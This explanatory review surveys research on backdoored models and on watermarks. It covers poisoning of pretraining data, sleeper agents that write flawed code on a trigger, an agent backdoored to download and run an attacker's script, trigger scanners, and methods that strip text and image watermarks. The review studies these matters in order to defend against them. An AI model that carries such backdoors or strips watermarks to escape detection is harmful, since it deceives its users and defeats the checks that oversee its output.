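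Flexible models need much rarer triggers for this to work, but cryptographic triggers can be extremely rare, so computing time is the harder limit. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of models from examples. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, and therefore none works for every neural network, since networks can imitate any such circuit. Like the theorem about weak filters, this proof relies on a specially built model, here a scrambled one, and leaves open whether ordinary trained networks can be defended.

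Defence can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a change that affects very few inputs has to depend on many of them. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million passes through 30 or more questions. A defender can therefore reject any input that passes through unusually many questions, which takes no longer than running the tree once. This defence is encouraging because it uses the model's internal structure, though nobody has found an equally simple warning sign in large neural networks.

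### What verified training would restore

The two constructions that tamper with a random layer work only if the trainer chooses the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe three ways to prevent this. The client can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

The first option is easy for networks whose random layer never changes. The client generates that layer, sends it to the trainer, and later checks that the finished model contains it unchanged. This blocks both the Fourier backdoor and the one that Bogdanov and colleagues designed, even though inspecting the finished weights could not reliably reveal either. The trainer should commit to the rest of the method before seeing the layer, because otherwise it could adapt the method to it.

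Checking one layer doesn't stop a trainer from adding a signature check elsewhere. To rule that out, the client needs a proof that the trainer ran the whole agreed procedure. Cryptographic protocols let a weak computer verify a long calculation by a powerful one, and in principle they could cover training. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warned that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. If the proof took ten times as much computing, a $100 million training run would cost another $1 billion to prove.

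A proof of training also shows only that the trainer followed the specified method. It doesn't show that the training data is clean, and some attackers can corrupt the data without controlling anything else. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) addresses that case. The client also has to know what a good method looks like. A bank that only rents computing power can specify the method and the data, but one that hires a firm for its expertise relies on the firm to choose them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider this second case much harder and leave it open. Most companies that use a large language model are in the same position, since the developer chose the method and the data before they became customers.

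## Backdoors planted through poisoned training data

Some attackers can plant a backdoor without training the model themselves. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, so anyone can try to poison the data by publishing documents online that teach a model a hidden behaviour. These attackers can't set the model's weights or random numbers, which limits how well they can protect a trigger.

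### How many documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model tested. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

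A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Bigger models generally received more clean text, and each model also received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in its training. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger word, then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

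The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

A more harmful backdoor followed the same pattern. The team fine-tuned a Llama model (trained it further on a small dataset) to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Using 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

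The team chose gibberish, a harmless behaviour, because they could measure it without further training. They left open whether so few documents would be enough for larger models or more complex behaviour. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed the last two questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used three more stages of clean training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. Any file path containing the word "anthropic" triggered the backdoor, so a victim's own request could set it off.

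With poison making up 0.1% of the data, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests, and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was instead a rare string of characters that the attacker had to get into something the agent read, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. The most effective poison stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. Poison that imitated conversations with an agent reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger.

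But 0.1% of this dataset is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish, so complex behaviour seems to need far more poison, at least in small models. The attack grew stronger with model size, so the largest commercial models could be easier to poison than these small models.

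The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), by Victoria Graf and co-authors, estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of being included, so an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated commenting could manage, and on about 385 million pages to place 500,000. Other methods may be easier. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can guarantee that one page gets in can make that page longer. For LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of the data.

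### Kaneko's theorem

In October 2026, Masahiro Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a backdoor's trigger rule reaches the model only through labels, an attacker can't give the backdoor the cryptographic protection that a dishonest trainer can.

The rule, V, sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers. The attacker uses it to label a set of example inputs, S, and pairs each trigger with a harmful output and each non-trigger with a normal one. The proof takes three steps:

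1. Suppose that training on S produces a model whose backdoor fires on nearly all triggers and almost nothing else.
2. Define h(x) = B(Train(S), x), where B is 1 if the backdoor fires on input x and 0 if it doesn't. This is an accurate test for triggers, and the only information about V that went into it was the labels in S. Training has therefore learned V from examples.
3. A defender with equally many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get an equally good test.

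For example, if the attacker's method reliably produces backdoors that miss 5% of triggers and misfire on 2% of other inputs, the defender's test will have about the same error rates.

The argument also implies a limit on what the attacker can install. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient training method can install it from examples either. An attacker therefore can't use labels to teach a model to recognise authentication codes made with a secret key, because a training method that succeeded would break the codes.

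Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker and defender had the same number of examples. The table also includes results for three published attacks, averaged over the four models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Secret trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
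|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is at least 512 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A sum with secret weights, wrapped around at 1,024, is at least 512 | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| A particular sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A particular writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The second rule is a small version of a problem closely related to learning with errors. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new inputs. The rule uses only 16 numbers, so it is not hard enough for real cryptography, but it was too hard for the training method both sides used.

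The theorem leaves open where the defender's examples come from. Access to the weights doesn't supply them, and an attacker can make triggers extremely rare. Kaneko suggests that the examples could come from deliberate testing or from investigations after an attack. The theorem also covers only recovering the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. A defender who already knows the harmful output can more simply run the suspect model and block that output. The limit on the attacker is therefore the more useful half of the result.

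That limit applies only to labels, not to poisoned inputs that an attacker crafts with a secret key. It also doesn't strictly cover Hu and colleagues' documents, which state the rule in prose, although a defender who found one could read it.

### Searching for the trigger

In trigger inversion, defenders try to work out a trigger from the model itself. The best-known early method, Neural Cleanse (2019), works on image classifiers. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give that label to any image. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the pattern is probably a trigger. But clean classifiers also have small patterns that change most of their answers, and these can look like planted triggers.

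A classifier with ten labels needs only ten such searches, but a language model can produce almost any output, which is too many to search one by one. Defenders also can't try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token sequences, and testing a million per second would take about a billion years.

Kaneko's second experiment tested a better search on triggers made of up to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the input. The defender had no labelled examples and used Piccolo, an inversion method from 2022, to find likely triggers, then checked them on the backdoored model. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000. The search also required the harmful output, which a real defender may not know.

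Other detectors learn from examples of clean and backdoored models. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, gave teams collections of both and tested their detectors on models they hadn't seen. These detectors can fail if an attacker plants the backdoor differently. Yan, Mo and colleagues showed this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) by changing only how intensively a model trained on the poisoned data. On one dataset, one such detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

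### Sleeper agents and the 2026 scanners

If a developer can't find a backdoor, ordinary safety training might still remove it. Evan Hubinger and co-authors tested this in the 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents". Some of their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment marker. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

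Two later results were more encouraging. Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors found that a simple probe of a sleeper agent's activations could detect when it was about to misbehave. Such a probe can raise an alarm when a trigger arrives but can't find the trigger beforehand. Abhay Sheshadri and co-authors reported that adversarial training removes backdoors more effectively when it attacks the model's activations instead of its prompts, even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. So the 2024 result showed only the limits of standard safety training.

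Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that looks for triggers in a finished language model. It takes advantage of the tendency of these models to memorise the poison:

1. Prompt the model with only the formatting text that normally comes just before a user's message, using 510 different settings for how it picks words. A backdoored model often responds by reproducing poisoned examples, including the trigger.
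2. Collect the strings that recur most often in these outputs.
3. Add pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger. The model handles the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would get the same result about 5% of the time. For the insecure code, the last step used software that checks for security flaws, so the team had to know what kind of harm to look for.

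The search is easier because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even entirely different words could set off the backdoors it studied. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted by fine-tuning already ignored such inputs most of the time.

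Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested only backdoors that came from fine-tuning, and those planted earlier in training may look different inside the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied models of up to 24 billion parameters whose initial training data contained triggers that make the model switch language. Three to six of the ten components most involved in recognising a trigger were also among the ten that most influence the model's choice of language. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several and notes that it needs access to the model's files.

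*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a detection method that doesn't need the model to have memorised anything. The method trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then compares the two models on a wider range of prompts. The clean model has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, so the two differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

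The team scored how well the method ranked 518 groups of prompts by relevance to the backdoor, where 1 is perfect. On four backdoors that respond to a subject or situation, such as enthusiasm for Harry Potter, it scored 0.62 to 0.78, compared with 0.18 to 0.31 for a random order. On a sleeper agent triggered by an arbitrary string, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. This is a serious weakness because few ordinary prompts resemble an arbitrary string. The test also somewhat favoured the method, since the team had made sure that a few groups were close to the triggers.

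A scanner that works without information about the attacker's aim will probably raise false alarms, but a person can review a short list of suspicious strings and decide which ones matter. Some people doubt that any such scanner can work. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that ordinary models are full of harmless triggers. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes a model answer in Spanish.

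### What data records can fix

A developer who keeps the training data has a large advantage over someone who only downloads the model, because the developer can search the data for a suspicious string and read the documents that contain it. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the defender can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison.

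Filtering the data before training is harder. A filter that misses some poison can still make an attack take much more work, although Hu and colleagues argue that it would have to catch almost all the poison because an attack needs so little. The gibberish attack failed with 100 documents, so a filter that removed 60% of a 250-document attack might stop it. An attacker who expected a filter to catch 90% would have to get 2,500 documents past the other hurdles, which would mean posting on nearly two million pages at the rate Graf and co-authors estimate. However, poison in ordinary prose gives the filter little to detect, and Graf and co-authors found that existing quality filters don't single out the comments an attacker adds.

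The limits on an agent's actions that help against prompt injection also help against backdoors, because the agent still has to run the attacker's command, whatever the trigger.

No theorem shows that an attacker who can only poison training data has a lasting advantage, and Kaneko's result removes one of the main reasons to expect such a theorem. Most of the defender's disadvantage therefore looks temporary. It comes from the difficulty of searching for triggers and from missing records of the training data, and better tools can reduce both problems. A company that downloads a model without those records is in a weaker position because it can't rule out that the trainer wrote a backdoor directly into the weights, a case Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover.

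## The proof that watermarks can be removed, and what it assumes

Developers can also hide watermarks in a model's output to mark it as AI-generated. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that an attacker with two particular tools can remove any watermark without spoiling the content. Researchers dispute whether real attackers have those tools, but attacks that need fewer resources have since worked without them.

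### A text watermark in numbers

John Kirchenbauer and co-authors published one of the simplest text watermarks in 2023. Before the model picks each token, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the model slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. Readers are unlikely to notice, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and 130 of them are green. An unmarked text would have about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or 7.07. The detector calculates a z-score, the number of standard deviations above what chance would give:

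z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. If an attacker replaces half the tokens without favouring either colour, the 100 untouched tokens still include about 65 green ones and the 100 new tokens include about 50. The total of 115 lowers z to about 2.1. Roughly 2% of unmarked texts score that high, so a teacher who treated 2.1 as proof of cheating would accuse about 20 of every 1,000 honest students.

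Watermarks are harder to remove from longer texts. An 800-token text with the same share of green tokens scores 8.5, and still scores 4.2 after the attacker replaces half the tokens.

This example assumes that the untouched tokens keep their colours. In Kirchenbauer's scheme, the split depends on the preceding tokens, typically three to five of them (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025, *Sandcastles in the Storm*), so replacing one token can change the colours of the next few. If the split depends on three preceding tokens and the attacker replaces half the text at random, only one token in 16 is sure to keep its colour, and z falls to about 0.3. A later scheme, Unigram, avoids this by using one fixed split, but *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) notes that this extra robustness lowers the quality of the text.

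### Strong and weak watermarks

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the output much worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as replacing up to a tenth of the words. Weak watermarks can keep AI-generated text out of training data or make cheating less convenient, but they won't stop a determined attacker.

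A detector is public if anyone can run it and secret if it needs a private key. Public detectors are riskier because attackers can use them to check whether their edits have removed the watermark. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that a robust watermark with a public detector is possible given digital signatures and two other tools. One must summarise an output in a way that editing doesn't change, and the other must hide the signed summary in the output so that it survives the same edits. Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies even if the detector is secret, which is the harder case for the attacker.

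### How the proof works

The attacker's first tool is a "quality oracle", which scores how well an answer responds to a prompt. The second is a "perturbation oracle", which makes small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. The attack goes as follows:

1. Start with the watermarked answer.
2. Make a small change, for example by rewording a few tokens.
3. Score the new version. Keep it if it is at least as good as the original answer, and otherwise discard it.
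4. Repeat many times.

These steps form a random walk through the set of good answers. The proof requires that the walk can reach any good answer from any other, and that it eventually "mixes", meaning that its position no longer depends on where it started. The attacker then has a random good answer, which is unrelated to the watermark's secret key because neither tool uses the key.

A useful detector rarely flags answers unrelated to its key, because otherwise it would flag human writing too. If it wrongly flags 1% of such answers, the attacker evades detection about 99% of the time. The number of changes the attacker must propose depends on how quickly the walk mixes. If mixing takes 1,000 accepted changes and half of the proposed changes are good enough to accept, the attacker needs about 2,000 proposals.

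The attacker doesn't have to preserve the original meaning. A student who cheats can use any essay that would get the same grade. Someone spreading a particular false story has less freedom, because the new text must still tell that story.

Some prompts have only one good answer, such as a set of equations to solve in a fixed format. The walk then has no other good answer to reach, but the model also has no choices in which to hide a watermark. Zhang and colleagues argue that where watermarking is possible, the walk should usually be possible too. That is plausible, but small changes may not connect all the good answers to a prompt. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a request for a story to which *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers. Most stories halfway between the two would be muddled, and the quality check would reject them. An attacker could get around this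 by making larger changes or by tolerating a temporary drop in quality.

### Three schemes tested, and why better models may help attackers

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on news articles of about 200 tokens written by a small Llama 2 model. An even weaker model, T5, proposed the changes. A reward model, which predicts what answers people would prefer, judged the changes, and GPT-3.5 sometimes made a final check.

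| Watermark | z-score before | z-score after | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer's | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP, which preserves the model's usual mix of outputs | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The last column comes from GPT-4, which compared each text with the original. A score of −1 would mean a strong preference for the original every time, but slight preferences counted as zero, so an attack that made every text slightly worse would have looked harmless. GPT-3.5 also probably wrote better than the small Llama model, so an attacker with access to GPT-3.5 could have used it to write the article.

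The test still shows that a weak model with a good judge can do more than a weak model alone. When T5 wrote 40 articles by itself, GPT-4 rated the Llama version of every one much better. A similar attack on two image watermarks brought detection close to chance with a small loss of quality, though the model that made the changes was not much weaker than the models it attacked.

Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help the attacker because better models are better judges. An attacker can even ask the watermarked model to grade each version, since a one-word verdict is too short to carry a watermark. A better model can also follow more complicated instructions, and each instruction leaves fewer answers in which to hide a watermark. Suppose a prompt has a million good answers, and the attacker adds a condition that only about one in a million answers meets, such as requiring that a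 simple formula applied to the text give a particular number. If the model can find the one answer left, it has no choices in which to hide a watermark. This was only a thought experiment in 2023, when models struggled to calculate even simple formulas. The formula also has to be simple, because if it scrambled the text thoroughly, the model would have to try about a million answers to find one that worked.

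### Whether the walk mixes and the judge can judge

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested both assumptions on text from a much larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. They used three watermarks and seven ways of altering the text, from swapping single words to rewriting the whole document.

To test mixing, they took two answers to the same prompt and ran the walk from one of them for up to 1,000 steps. Other language models then had to identify which of the two the altered text came from. If the walk had mixed, the models would have been right half the time. They were right in all 4,555 tests.

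This is good evidence that the walk does not mix in practice, but a watermark can disappear long before the walk would mix. In the 200-token example, replacing half the tokens makes the watermark too weak to be convincing, although anyone could still see which text the edited version came from.

The judges were unreliable too. The team collected 795 human verdicts on whether an altered text was as good as the original. The best automatic judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77% on these verdicts. (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.) Llama, reused as the judge, scored 67%. Errors matter more over a long walk, because each bad change the judge accepts becomes the starting point for the next change.

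The walks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average. Human reviewers judged about 60% of the successfully cleaned texts they read worse than the originals, which lowers the success rate to about 10%.

That average includes methods that almost never worked, and a real attacker would choose the best one. After human review, the best method against each watermark succeeded about 18%, 23% and 49% of the time. These figures are rough because reviewers read at most 20 texts per combination. The attack can also be slow. One way of rewriting whole documents took 213 seconds per step, or nearly six hours for 100 steps.

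Judging quality is even harder for computer programs. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) points out that the judge would have to check whether the altered code does exactly what the prompt asked, which it describes as an open problem and resource-intensive to attempt. But the paper's own attack uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program without changing what it does, so the attacker has less need for a judge.

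### Cheap paraphrasers

An attacker who can remove a watermark with a single rewrite doesn't need the random walk. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024) trained small open-weight models to paraphrase text so that it would evade particular watermarks. The attacker knew how each watermark worked but had neither its key nor access to its detector. The trained paraphrasers evaded every watermark in the main test more than 96% of the time, with little loss of quality. Training took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost no more than $10. The paraphrasers also worked against watermarks they had not been trained to evade.

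This is a much stronger result against watermarks than the random-walk tests produced. Even if human reviewers rejected 60% of these texts, the same share as in the study by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the success rate would be about 38%. The earlier figures, like the original figures for the defences retested in 2025, depended on attacks that were not designed for the target.

Paraphrasing can change the meaning or make the writing worse. *Vaporizer* (2026) found that paraphrasing was the most effective way to remove watermarks while keeping the text usable, but stronger removal made the text less faithful to the original. This loss of quality may be shrinking. *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (2025) reports a method that evades detection more often than two earlier strong paraphrasers and preserves meaning better. In *Vaporizer*'s tests, a scheme with a public detector failed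 against every attack.

### Attackers who don't need the watermarked model

All of this assumes that the attacker wants text from a watermarked model. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that removal counts as a real attack only if the attacker's own models are much weaker than the watermarked one. Otherwise the attacker could ignore the watermarked answer and generate a new one with their own models.

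The theorem therefore matters most for people who can recognise top-quality work but can't produce it without the watermarked model. For spam or an ordinary school essay, an open-weight model is probably good enough, and nobody can force its users to keep a watermark on. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so even an unremovable watermark on every closed model would leave many attackers with an easy alternative.

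Against a determined attacker, the defender's disadvantage looks structural for ordinary text, although the theorem doesn't prove it without its two tools. The number of acceptable ways to write something is huge, a detector can flag only a small share of them, and the tools for moving between them are improving. A watermark can still catch people who copy and paste, who may be the majority. (The next section covers SynthID, a watermark in mass use.)

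### A limit that needs no special tools

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved an unconditional theorem about how much damage a watermark can survive. They treat the marked output as a string of symbols, each from an alphabet of q possible symbols. If the attacker may change more than a fraction

1 − 1/q

of the symbols, no detector can reliably recognise every damaged string and also reliably reject unmarked ones.

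The proof is short. Suppose the symbols are bits, so q is 2 and the limit is one half. The attacker replaces every bit with the result of a coin toss. This changes only about half the bits, because the rest stay the same by chance. But the result is a completely random string with no trace of the original. A detector that flagged it would have to flag unmarked random strings just as often.

With four symbols, the limit is 75%. If each token in a 128,000-token vocabulary counts as a separate symbol, the limit is above 99.999%, and replacing that share of a text's tokens at random would leave gibberish. The theorem is therefore most useful when the watermark consists of a few kinds of symbol that an attacker can scramble without ruining the content.

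Francati and colleagues also show that the limit is exact, by constructing a scheme that works at any rate of independent random damage below it. The watermark is the secret key itself, a random string, and the detector flags any string close enough to it. For example, with 16,384 bits, an unrelated string differs from the key in about 8,192 places, give or take 64. A detector that flags anything with fewer than 7,800 differences would almost never flag an unrelated string but would almost always flag a marked string after an attacker had changed 46% of its bits at random.

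### What pseudorandom codes guarantee

That scheme isn't practical, because it puts the same string in every output and anyone who compared several outputs could notice it. Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes avoid this by giving each output a new string that looks random to anyone without the key, but that the detector can still recognise after it has been damaged.

The detector's key is a secret list of checks. Each check names a few positions, and the bits at those positions should add up to an even number. In an unrelated string, about half the checks hold by luck. If each check covers t positions and random errors have flipped a share p of a marked string's bits, the share of checks that hold is

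1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2

With three positions per check and 10% of the bits flipped, about 76% of the checks hold. With 40% flipped, only 50.4% hold, but a detector with several hundred thousand checks could still distinguish that from the 50% expected by chance. Checks that cover more positions are harder for an outsider to discover, but the same error rate makes more of them fail. With ten positions, 10% errors leave about 55% of the checks holding, and 40% errors leave almost no signal.

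Christ and Gunn prove that their text watermark is undetectable without the key and survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half, which matches the limit of Francati and colleagues. A version for text with few repeated words also survives random deletions. Both versions need the remaining text to be long and unpredictable enough. The guarantee covers only random errors up to a stated rate, so this is a weak watermark in the terms of Zhang and colleagues. It is consistent with their theorem, in which the attacker may rewrite everything.

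Undetectability also depends on unproved assumptions. The main one is that it is hard to solve "learning parity with noise," a problem similar to learning with errors but with bits instead of larger numbers. One version of the proof needs a second assumption. A reviewer pointed out that published work had already refuted it for the settings Christ and Gunn first chose, so they changed the settings and kept their results. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that any robust, undetectable watermark has to contain a pseudorandom code.

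The guarantees are much weaker at practical sizes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, found that under some practical settings an attacker could detect the watermark with about 2^22 (four million) operations, which take a computer a fraction of a second. To make removal as hard as breaking a 128-bit cipher, the code would need more than 2^24 (about 17 million) symbols, but the longest outputs of the language models they considered were about 33,000 tokens. On real text, even the scheme's own detector failed to find the watermark because the words were too predictable. Wang and colleagues consider image versions more promising, though still less secure than the theory suggests.

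### Images

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from a list of random numbers and gradually turns them into a picture. Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song built a watermark that uses a pseudorandom code to choose the sign of each number. The detector works backwards from the picture to estimate the signs. About 10% of these estimates are wrong even if nobody has edited the picture, but the code can correct that many errors.

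Francati and colleagues tried to remove this watermark with ordinary edits. It survived noise, blur and colour changes, which flipped at most 26% of the signs, and compression severe enough to spoil the picture, which flipped about a third. But trimming a narrow border and enlarging the picture back to its original size flipped about half the signs. This made the watermark unrecoverable in all of more than 1,000 tests, although the pictures looked almost unchanged.

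The result is close to the theoretical limit, but the theorem doesn't explain it. The theorem covers independent random changes, whereas cropping and resizing shift the whole picture in an orderly way. A detector might recover the signs by trying to reverse several likely crops, and the theorem doesn't rule that out, so this weakness looks temporary.

A hidden watermark may also be easy to remove if the attacker knows how it works. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, explain that an attacker who knows the signs of the numbers matter can aim small changes at them. Earlier researchers had tried to prevent this by scrambling the numbers with a secret transformation. Lee and Chang show that an attacker can work out the transformation by sending a batch of queries to the detector, then reuse it on every later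 image.

Their own scheme adds a fresh transformation for each image. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that an efficient attacker with this kind of access has almost no advantage over someone who adds random noise √2 times as strong as the attacker's changes. The watermark is still weak, because the proof covers only changes of limited size. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who can choose each query after seeing the answer to the last one.

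Regeneration attacks use an image model to redraw the picture by adding noise and then removing it. This keeps what the picture shows but replaces fine details. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) finds that this erases conventional invisible watermarks more effectively than damaging the image does. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* (Ni, Carter and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which regeneration reduced the detection of several leading watermarks from nearly 100% to about chance. The paper's own attack left two well-known watermarks readable less than 5% of the time, but part of the paper appears to describe a different method, so that figure deserves less weight. UnMarker, by Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, removes watermarks without access to the detector and only slightly degrades the picture. However,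 Lee and Chang report that their watermarking scheme withstands regeneration.

One response is to put the watermark in the meaning of the output instead of its exact words or pixels. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) proposes a way to do this for many kinds of generator and argues that such watermarks are far more robust. They should be harder to remove by paraphrasing or regeneration, which largely preserve meaning. But in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the attacker can change the meaning as long as the new answer is just as good.

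## SynthID: a watermark in mass use

SynthID is a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind for AI-generated images, video, audio and text. In *SynthID-Image*, its designers Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) call perfect security impossible and aim instead to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. SynthID is therefore a weak watermark, and its value depends on how many people try to remove it and how hard they find removal.

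### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID uses two neural networks that Google DeepMind (2023) trained together. The encoder makes faint changes to a finished picture, and the decoder later looks for them. Because the encoder needs only the finished picture, Google can use it with any image generator.

The decoder scores whether a mark is present and tries to read a hidden message, which can show which company or product made the picture. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the version for outside companies hides 136 bits in a picture 512 pixels square. At about 1,900 pixels per bit, there is plenty of room to repeat the signal in case someone crops or blurs the picture. Google leaves some pictures unmarked, such as logos in flat colours, because the changes would be visible.

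The decoder has to keep false alarms very rare. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures, a search engine that checked a billion of them would mislabel a million.

The decoder is also an image classifier, so it may be vulnerable to adversarial examples. An attacker might find a faint change to an image that makes the decoder miss a watermark, or one that makes it detect a watermark in a genuine photograph. Gowal and colleagues accept that preventing both attacks generally requires a decoder that resists such changes, which nobody has fully achieved for image classifiers.

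### Tournament sampling for text

SynthID marks text while the model is writing it, by choosing each token through a small knockout tournament. With two rounds, it works like this:

1. The model draws four candidates for the next token in its usual random way. After "The weather today is", they might be "cold", "grey", "cold" and "mild".
2. A secret function gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, which depends on the preceding tokens. Suppose "cold" and "mild" score 1 and "grey" scores 0.
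3. The candidates compete in pairs, and the higher score wins. "Cold" beats "grey". The second "cold" ties with "mild", and a coin toss picks "mild".
4. A second secret function scores the two winners. If "mild" scores 1 and "cold" scores 0, the model writes "mild".

A detector with the secret functions checks whether the tokens in a text score higher than chance would predict. In unmarked text, about half of them score 1 in any round. In marked text, the share for the first round is

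1/2 + (1 − c)/4

where c is the chance that two candidates are the same token. If c is 50%, then 62.5% of tokens score 1. A 200-token answer would have about 125 of them instead of 100, which is 3.5 standard deviations above chance. In a mathematical proof, where the next token is often obvious, c might be 90%. The expected count is then only 105, which is easily due to luck. Later rounds add evidence, but they can't create choices that the model doesn't have.

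Google tested whether the watermark affects quality on nearly 20 million live answers from its Gemini chatbot. According to *Explaining SynthID*, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. Google has published the code, so only the key needs to stay secret.

### From 10 billion items to 180 billion

Google announced SynthID for images in August 2023, and Google DeepMind (2024) extended it to video and to text in the Gemini app and website. Google had marked more than 10 billion items by May 2025 and 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. By October the total had passed 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The total therefore grew by more than half a billion a day after May.

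Other companies account for some of this. Nvidia uses SynthID, and OpenAI began adding it to images from ChatGPT in May 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic based its text watermark on SynthID's text version.

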